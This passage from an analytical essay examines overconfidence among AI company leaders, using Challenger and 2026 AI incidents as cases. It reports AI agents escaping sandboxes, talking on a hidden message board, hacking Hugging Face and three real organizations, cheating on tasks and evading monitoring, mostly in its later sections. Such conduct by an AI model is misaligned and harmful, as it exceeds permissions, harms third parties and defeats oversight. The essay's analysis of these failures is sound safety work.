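The dialogues also offer little evidence that the skill is innate. Coral accepts that training helps, but she suspects that many people will prove unable to think this way. She quotes Schneier as saying that a security mindset is much harder to teach than technical knowledge, but he was introducing a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach it. Coral also mentions a professor who made students find a way to cheat by asking them for the first 100 digits of pi. If people either had the ability or lacked it, marks in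 security courses might form two clusters. One former student reports a single cluster, though exams that mostly test technical facts could easily miss the difference.

A claim that someone lacks the skill can also become impossible to answer. If Topaz disagrees with Coral, Coral can treat his disagreement as further proof that he doesn't understand. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, complained that he couldn't find a clear logical argument for the institute's view and had to construct one himself. He thought his version made sense if one accepted the premises, but he rejected them.

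That disagreement is much more useful, because other people can examine the premises. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found, and most readers can see why a hash is better than seven hidden keys once Coral explains it. A critic who thinks a leader has missed something should therefore name the assumption the leader is relying on, because a board can't check a claim that he "lacks the mindset".

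### What success at building AI shows

Some of the people working towards AGI when Yudkowsky wrote these essays later achieved a great deal. Shane Legg argued with him in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg expected making AGI safe to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so he thought a group that insisted on solving safety first probably wouldn't be the first to build one. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind, whose programs beat the best human players at Go and learned to predict the shapes of proteins.

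Yudkowsky wrote that AGI attracted people who failed to grasp how difficult it was, and that he didn't panic when another project promised general intelligence within five years. He allowed for exceptions and for stronger researchers joining later, so DeepMind isn't a counterexample. But someone who used his essay in 2008 to decide which AGI researchers to take seriously could easily have dismissed people who mattered a great deal.

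DeepMind's success is much weaker evidence about safety. Yudkowsky also wrote that a crowd of unexceptional researchers might produce AGI by keeping and sharing whatever worked, with about as much precise control over the result as natural selection had over the human mind. Researchers can quickly find out whether a program plays Go well and fix it if it doesn't, but they can't find out in the same way whether a much more capable system would stay under control.

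Suppose one leader in five has the skill needed to make a highly capable AI system safe (all figures here are invented). If leaders with the skill have a 60% chance of building such a system and the others have a 50% chance, a leader's success should raise the probability that she has the skill from 20% to only 23%. If safety work slows projects down, so that skilled leaders have a 40% chance instead, her success should lower it to 17%.

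The behaviour of present systems is more relevant. Goertzel notes that training can influence how language models behave, and takes this as a hint that people can teach values to an AI. This influence is evidence against the view that training would have no useful effect. But developers can still correct these models when they misbehave, so a leader could succeed with them without the skill that Coral describes.

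Building a capable system also doesn't show that the builder thought it would be safe. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Legg wrote that if somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he would prefer "a machine that will only probably kill us" to one whose makers hadn't considered safety.

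## Believing that one's own project is the safe one

Legg was comparing two builders and preferred the one who had at least thought about safety. Several founders have given a similar comparison as their reason for starting an AI company. They argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better that careful people build it first.

This argument could be right, but it depends on four premises. A leader can get any of them wrong through overplacement, that is, by overrating her company relative to its rivals.

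| Premise | How overplacement can enter |
| --- | --- |
| Someone will build it whatever we do. | She thinks good arguments could persuade her to stop but could never persuade her rivals. |
| We are safer than the people who would build it otherwise. | She judges her own company by its intentions and her rivals by their accidents. |
| Our joining won't speed up the race much. | She expects rivals to copy her precautions but not to hurry because of her products. |
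| We will keep our standards under pressure. | She thinks the pressure that changed her rivals won't change her. |

Moore and Healy's students placed themselves too high relative to others on easy quizzes and too low on hard ones. Making a superintelligence safe looks very hard, but a leader who believes her project is the safe one may be comparing how much each company cares about safety. Caring feels easy, and she knows her own sincerity better than anyone else's, so she may place her company too high.

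### What the founders said

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made the email public. When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, its founders wrote that the world needed a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

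Musk had a specific reason to distrust Google. If Anyone Builds It describes his falling-out with Larry Page, a Google co-founder. Page thought that machines might one day compete with people for resources and that the best should win, and he called Musk a "specieist" for taking the side of humans. Their disagreement showed a real difference between the two men, but it was weaker evidence about their laboratories. Google's laboratory was DeepMind, whose co-founder Legg had been debating AI safety for years.

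OpenAI's 2018 charter included a sensible protection against overplacement. OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The weakness is that OpenAI decides which projects qualify.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he thought the risk from AI depended on its builders' choices, so a careful company could make AI safer overall than it would be without that company. He rejected the idea of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. His strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and let competition spread them, rather than rush to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. For example, when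 new recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward.

He wrote this five years after the founding, so it is better evidence of how he defends the company now than of what he thought then. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting idea but worries that candidates may name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. This does more harm than good if even the most responsible company falls well short of what safety requires.

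Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, uses its name to claim that its project is safe. In its founding statement, the company said that it would have one goal and one product, and that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It also said that its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. This model gives some reason to expect the company to keep its standards, and outsiders can see whether it starts selling other products. But it may still feel pressure from investors or from a rival about to finish first.

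Musk's reasons for founding xAI fit the argument less well, because they don't require him to believe that his company is safer than the others. He preferred being a participant to being a spectator. He also thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen."

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that AI researchers now often say China will build superintelligence if they don't, although nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began. They are right that nobody cited China then, but Altman's email made the same argument about Google. The argument may be sound in both cases, but it may also be one that people use whenever they want to go ahead.

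### Five companies that each think they are safest

Suppose five companies each put the chance that their own system would cause a catastrophe at 5%, and the chance for each rival's system at 20%. At most one company can be right about all five systems, because if it is, the true chance for the other four is 20% and their makers have underestimated it. None is right if the true chance is 20% for every system, in which case each company has judged its rivals correctly but understated its own system's danger fourfold.

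This error can make joining the race look worthwhile. Suppose that only the first system matters and that a founder is deciding whether to compete with four other companies. She thinks the risk is 20% if she stays out. If she joins, each of the five companies is equally likely to finish first, and she thinks her own system would have a risk of only 5%, so she estimates the overall risk at 17%. But if her arrival makes everyone hurry, and this raises each company's risk by about 18% (from 20% to 23.5% for a rival), the overall risk is back to 20% and her joining has no benefit.

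Now suppose she has only an even chance of keeping her standards, and that her system will be as dangerous as the others if she doesn't. Her own risk is then 12.5%, the overall risk is 18.5%, and an increase of about 8% in everyone's risk would cancel the benefit. Modest doubts about two premises can therefore defeat the argument together, even if neither would alone.

The risk also depends on whether the race ends when one company wins. If all the companies go on to build their systems, and any one of them could independently cause a catastrophe, the risk rises from about 59% with four companies to 61% with five. Her company then adds to the risk even if it is the safest, unless it changes what the others do.

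Amodei's version of the argument is stronger than the case for simply being first, because he expects to change what rivals do. In this example, the founder would only have to lower each rival's risk from 20% to just under 19% to offset the danger she adds. If her own risk is really 20% too, she would have to lower each rival's to about 15%.

This hope is in some tension with the premise that AI will arrive whatever one company does. If rivals follow Anthropic's example so readily, they might also stop if it did. Amodei could answer that companies copy practices that help them recruit, and that stopping would be a far greater sacrifice. That is plausible, but it also suggests that the Race to the Top works best for precautions that require little sacrifice.

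### Differences that outsiders can check

If the leaders of five companies each say their own is the safest, a listener can't tell from their claims which one is right, though one of them may well be. A leader's belief is reasonable when it rests on differences that a neutral expert or a rival's engineers could check, rather than on something they can't check, such as whether the company's staff care more. Checkable differences include how well a company protects its models from theft, whether outside testers examined a system before release, and whether the company delayed a launch when a test went badly.

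The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, tries to make such a comparison twice a year in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, using public data and information from the companies themselves. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists the categories as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

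The Korean newspaper report *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) lists Anthropic first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, Meta with a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral with an F. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) notes that Anthropic led in five of the six categories.

The index therefore gives Anthropic's leaders some outside support for believing their company is safer than xAI, but none for believing it is safe. No company received an A in any category, and the report called the whole industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate". Anthropic's leaders could be right about their company's ranking and still badly overestimate its chance of success.

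The grades have several limits. The judges could see only what companies published or told them, and Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, so some low grades may partly reflect missing information. Mistral, which lets anyone download and modify its models, said the framework didn't suit its approach. The institute also isn't neutral about AI development, since in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause.

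An overall grade also combines very different things. The panel criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", which matter a great deal but are weak evidence of whether the company could control a superintelligence. Nobody knows how to convert a C+ into a probability of catastrophe, so we can't tell from the index whether the gap between Anthropic and xAI is anything like the gap between a 5% and a 20% chance of catastrophe.

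### A promise to pause

The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped internal red lines at which they had said they would stop development. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described this as "moving the goalposts". Anthropic's case is the most useful test of whether a company keeps its standards under pressure, because its reason for existing depends so heavily on keeping them.

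In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

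The argument for building first implies that a careful company shouldn't stop alone, because less careful ones would carry on and it would lose its influence over them. According to thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had already said in an essay that January that others would go ahead regardless. In November he added that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and the benefits are so great.

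Anthropic may have been right to change the policy. A company that no longer intends to keep a pledge should say so, and a pause by one company might achieve little. But competitors and the benefits of AI already existed when Anthropic made its pledge. Anyone who took it as proof that the company would pause even if others did not was overconfident, possibly including some of the people who wrote it.

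The new condition also removes the obligation to pause when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. If every company adopted the same rule, at most one could have a significant lead over all the others, so at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would.

### The call to slow down

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if companies used the time to improve alignment.

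Anthropic immediately committed to only one of Amodei's three steps, giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. The others were for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and for governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. The last step partly addresses Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier complaint that people who invoke China should at least raise the topic of a treaty.

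Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Google DeepMind also supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

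These replies weaken the premise that someone will build powerful AI no matter what anyone else does. If the main competitors would all slow down together, the pace depends partly on whether they can reach an agreement and trust one another to keep it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason to defect.

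Overplacement could make agreement harder still. Suppose an agreement would reduce every company's risk to 10%. A leader who puts her own risk at 5% and her rivals' at 20%, and who is 80% sure of finishing first, expects a risk of 8% without the agreement, so she would refuse to sign. If her system is really as dangerous as the others, the risk without the agreement is 20%, and signing would have halved it.

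The first outside look at Anthropic after the essay came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI.

METR's measurement of Anthropic's progress bears on the premise that a careful company can join the race without speeding it up. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although METR didn't measure Anthropic's effect on rivals. The measurement also doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice, because most of the period it covers came before the essay.

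Outsiders also can't check much of METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. If speed is dangerous, the second reason gives a company a sound safety case for withholding the evidence that others would need to judge how safe it is.

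On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems could become.

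The delay is evidence that Anthropic will give up some speed without waiting for its rivals. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But smaller-scale research continued, which would recover part of the lost time. Anthropic also chose to delay, whereas the old pledge was supposed to bind it even when stopping was inconvenient.

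Some critics suspect a commercial motive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the regulation Amodei wants would burden new companies more than established ones like Anthropic, which had raised about $81 billion in a stock market listing eleven days before the November announcement. This doesn't refute his proposals, because a rule can favour Anthropic and still make AI safer. But a leader who is sure that her company is the safe one may not notice when a rule mainly protects its position, which is a reason for people outside the company to help write the rules.

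Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi objects that he doesn't explain why he believes this, or why Anthropic would notice if it were false and then stop. The objection is harder to dismiss now that the company has dropped its earlier pledge. Before it trains its next model, Anthropic could answer part of the objection by publishing which test results would make it stop and who outside the company would see them.

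## Getting used to risk and explaining away warnings

Publishing in advance which results would make a company stop only helps if its leaders still find those results alarming when they arrive. That alarm often fades gradually. Something happens that the designers had ruled out, no disaster follows, and people begin to treat it as normal. A slightly worse deviation then looks like a small step. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

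A company can come to accept a large risk without anyone deciding to take it. Suppose a company stops work only when a fault is more than 50% worse than the worst one it has already survived (the numbers are invented). If each of the next six faults is 50% worse than the last, the company never stops work, and the sixth is about 11 times as bad as the original fault.

### Challenger

On several flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded or leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA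 could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The higher figure came from counting past failures. NASA's range safety officer looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Many of the failures were on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. Very careful inspection might bring that below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two of these rockets, so its risk was double that of a single rocket.

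NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people. Because the shuttle carried people, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If they meant that it ought to be, they had started from the ideal and made hardly any corrections.

Not all engineers gave high estimates of the risk. NASA's managers again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, this time for the shuttle's main engines, and NASA's engineers put it at 1 in 300. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Technical knowledge evidently didn't stop people from giving a low estimate for their own product.

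Officials also took earlier successes as evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance of that anyway. The accident was much stronger evidence. Someone who had given the managers' figure a 99% chance of being right and the engineers' figure 1% should have been about 89% sure of the engineers' figure afterwards. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

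### How a warning became a safety margin

On one earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode. If a new bridge carries its expected load and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

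A safe flight with an eroded ring is some evidence that erosion is harmless, but it is much stronger evidence that the engineers don't understand the joint. Suppose they start out 90% sure that they understand it (these numbers are invented too). If they are right, erosion has a 1% chance of appearing on a flight and never destroys the shuttle. If they are wrong, it has a 30% chance of appearing and then a 5% chance of destroying the shuttle. After seeing erosion once, they should be only 23% sure that they understand the joint. The safe landing should raise that only to 24%, yet it reassured NASA's officials, who seem to have learned very little from the erosion.

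Standards also slipped when definitions changed. NASA originally wanted two sample engines to run without failure for twice the certified time, and the US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When NASA found cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, it made that the limit, which left no margin. Some people then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

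Feynman thought officials altered the rules, often with arguments that seemed logical, because engineers couldn't meet the launch schedule under the original ones. He left open whether the managers believed their risk figure or quoted it to protect NASA's funding. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* quotes him as saying that the Challenger accident followed "warning after warning after warning".

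Feynman saw no gradual lowering of standards in one part of NASA, the testing of the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested the software the way a customer looking for faults would. The tests had turned up an unexpected error only about six times, and each time NASA carefully studied how it had arisen. But managers had recently suggested cutting the tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history, which would have meant using the group's good record as a reason to drop the tests that produced it.

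### AI leaders' own figures

AI leaders who talk about catastrophe seldom give risk estimates as low as those NASA's managers gave for the space shuttle. Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and added that this left a 75% to 90% chance that "everything goes fine". A former head of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence put it between 10% and 90%.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the essay accompanying If Anyone Builds It, compare such figures with the standards of bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Even Amodei's lower figure, 10%, is 10,000 times that. If a bridge had a 10% to 25% chance of killing just one person, they say, the government would close it immediately. They think AI researchers have become so used to exchanging these estimates that a double-digit chance of catastrophe no longer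 shocks them.

The comparison shows how much risk society usually lets engineers impose on the public, but it is a poor measure of overconfidence. Bridge engineers can support their figure with experience of thousands of bridges, while NASA's managers quoted the same 1 in 100,000 without any such support. An AI leader who quoted it for superintelligence might sound as responsible as a bridge engineer, but would have much less basis for the number than Amodei has for his. Amodei's figure may still be too low, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, or too high, but we can't tell which from its size alone.

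A bridge engineer's risk estimate also describes her own bridge, which she can refuse to build. Amodei was talking about AI as a whole, so he couldn't bring the risk to zero by closing Anthropic. His decision should rest on how much Anthropic changes the risk, which depends on the premises in the previous section. But this is only a partial answer, because if a bridge company learned that a rival was about to open a bridge with a 20% chance of collapse, people would expect it to call the authorities before starting a somewhat safer bridge of its own.

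### High estimates that change nothing

A leader can give a reasonable estimate of the danger and still have stopped responding to it. One way to check is to ask her what she would do differently if she thought the risk was 1% instead of 20%. If the release dates, spending and staffing would all be the same, the estimate isn't affecting her decisions. Training in calibration wouldn't help, because it improves estimates and hers is already reasonable.

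Some leaders have reasons to continue even if they don't think the risk is low. They may think rivals would build the technology anyway, or that its benefits justify the gamble. An engineer may believe her work barely affects the outcome but pays very well. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this explains some behaviour, though they think cynics make too much of it. A few people don't regard human extinction as the worst result. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has asked whether it would be so bad if AI took over and killed everyone, since earlier species also gave way to later ones. He disagrees with most people about values, so a better forecast wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

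Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many leaders don't quite believe their own figures. They quote someone who said, before starting a leading AI company, that AI will probably end the world but that there will be great companies in the meantime. They find no grief or horror in the remark. They could be right about that speaker, but tone is weak evidence, because surgeons can also discuss death rates calmly and still believe them. A company's response to its own accidents is better evidence, since a company that stops work loses time and money. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had accidents serious enough to test this.

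### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to keep the models off the internet. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. It also didn't run the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so the tests were safe only if the sandboxes kept the models isolated.

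There were several warning signs. In its technical report, OpenAI says that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

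The decision of 27 June resembles NASA's treatment of the O-rings. People saw something that the design was meant to prevent, no disaster had followed, and they let the test continue. The decision to resume in July is less similar, because OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, so they can't have got used to it. That is closer to the poor communication Feynman found between NASA's managers and engineers. In both cases the company kept its main assumption, and the July repair dealt with only one service.

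Hindsight makes it easy to judge people too harshly for dismissing a warning. Security staff receive many alarms, and accounts of a disaster naturally leave out the ones they were right to dismiss. OpenAI itself concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

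OpenAI's explanation is more open to criticism. Its technical report called the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other models away from their goals. But the individual factors were not rare. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The company also described cheating on tasks as a common problem, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. Even if each of the three factors appeared in only a fifth of runs, independently of the others, all three would occur together in about eight of every thousand runs.

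But OpenAI also called the break-in a "warning shot", and its later remedy was much broader than the July repair. It now requires monitoring for all training by reward and all testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved, use tools. It also wrote clearer rules about who can stop or restart a run. After the most severe alarms, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas on 27 June staff had needed a reason to stop the test.

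OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the monitoring would detect a different incident, because the company refined its methods with this one in mind.

### Anthropic's three breached organizations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the break-ins. One model had published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

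Anthropic assumed that the tests, which ran on a partner's computers, had no internet access, and told the models so. The tests did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. On 30 July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in the software around the models and how the tests were run, rather than in what the models were inclined to do.

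That explanation was partly right. The models had reason to think everything they found was part of an exercise, and the newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. But Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognized that the system was real in all four of its runs and carried on each time. The open connection let that model reach a real company, but it doesn't explain why the model continued.

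A few days later, on 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection couldn't be the reason. By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had added two alignment problems to the company's explanation. The models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in documents about earlier models, so it had warnings too, though less specific ones than OpenAI's.

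The milder explanation also went to Congress, in a letter stating that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The letter is on a list by Anthropic's critic Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin says Anthropic later walked this back. The change counts in Anthropic's favour, since a company determined to explain a warning away would have kept the first account.

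Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Even if the chance of such a breach were only 1 in 100,000 per run, the shuttle failure rate that Feynman called fantasy, there would be a 76% chance of at least one breach in 141,006 independent runs. A company that tests on this scale needs either an extremely low failure rate or several defences that don't all fail together, and Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on one defence.

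| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption | The isolation would hold. | The tests had no internet access. |
| Earlier warnings | Staff saw unauthorized activity in May, June and early July. | Earlier models had shown similar behaviour. |
| Explanation | A rare combination of events, but also a "warning shot". | At first mainly an operational failure, later also two alignment problems. |
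| First remedy | Repair one service and resume testing. | Stop all cybersecurity tests. |
| Later remedy | Broader monitoring, stronger isolation and rules for stopping runs. | Several layers of defence, including for outside testers. |

Anthropic's first remedy was broader partly because the company acted after OpenAI's public failure, when the danger was much harder to dismiss. In its later rules for outside testers, Anthropic also addresses a cause of OpenAI's incident by asking them to check beforehand that each task can be solved.

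### Evidence that the companies corrected course

For several weeks, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments, the tasks models practise on to earn rewards. Most reward-based training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them.

Its actions before the incidents are better evidence that it still cared about deviations, because it was under less public pressure to act then. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those environments for repair. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

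Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automatic flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training too long. The spring work also left out the tests, especially those that outside companies ran. The accident came from something missing from the list of dangers that Anthropic had corrected.

The company did test one of its explanations, that training on flawed tasks teaches models to cheat and then to do more serious harm. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with such tasks. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The difference supports the explanation and suggests that the repairs were worthwhile, but it can't show that the public models are safe, since two of the models in the July report were not experimental.

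OpenAI's record after August is mixed. It had paused some training and delayed its largest planned run, but in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training again and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its defences. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The September incident shows that the August reforms were incomplete, though not that they were insincere.

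Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it re-evaluated its safety practices. This is stronger evidence of correction than another promise, because delaying a product delays revenue. But OpenAI was under heavy pressure at the time. Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena over Hugging Face that same week, so the delay can't show how OpenAI would act without outside scrutiny.

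By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Some of those cases may have been trivial, but the number makes it harder to describe Hugging Face as an outlier. In the same week, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, disclosed several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

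### Outsiders who can say that a limit has passed

NASA's software testers kept their standards partly because their job was to find faults, not to launch shuttles. Outside evaluators could play the same role for an AI company if they can see enough and publish what they find. The terms for METR's work at Anthropic used to be weak. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from the company's own report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic didn't veto or redact anything, but evaluators may write more cautiously when they know the company can block publication.

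METR's terms improved in October, when six of its employees received office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

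Outside access has already led to a disagreement over whether a model had crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Both judgements can be true, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low. If Anthropic later raised the threshold merely because the July models had caused no catastrophe, it would be making the same mistake as the NASA officials who set the limit for turbine blades at the point where they had found cracks.

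## How leaders' forecasts have turned out

Selection, optimistic planning and growing used to risk could all make AI leaders overconfident. Finding out whether they are requires comparing their forecasts with what happened, and the answer depends heavily on which forecasts one picks.

### Choosing which forecasts to score

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public scorecard of the "loudest" predictions about AI. Five of them had come due by September 2026, and only the prediction that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The 80% failure rate is less damning than it sounds, because predictions often attract attention for being bold, and bold predictions usually fail.

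In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor found that most of the forecasts she graded for 2025 overestimated progress. She warns that people who expect impressive AI soon are more likely to make notable short-term predictions.

It is fairer to choose forecasts without regard to their outcome, so the table includes forecasts from heads of AI projects, or from their companies, that had a deadline no later than July 2027. Safety claims are included even without a deadline, because hardly any have one. The table covers only well-known forecasts, not all those that fit the rule, so the share that failed is a poor estimate of how often leaders are wrong.

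| Type | Speaker | Date | Claim | Outcome | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months. | AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, and far less at many other companies. | Missed |
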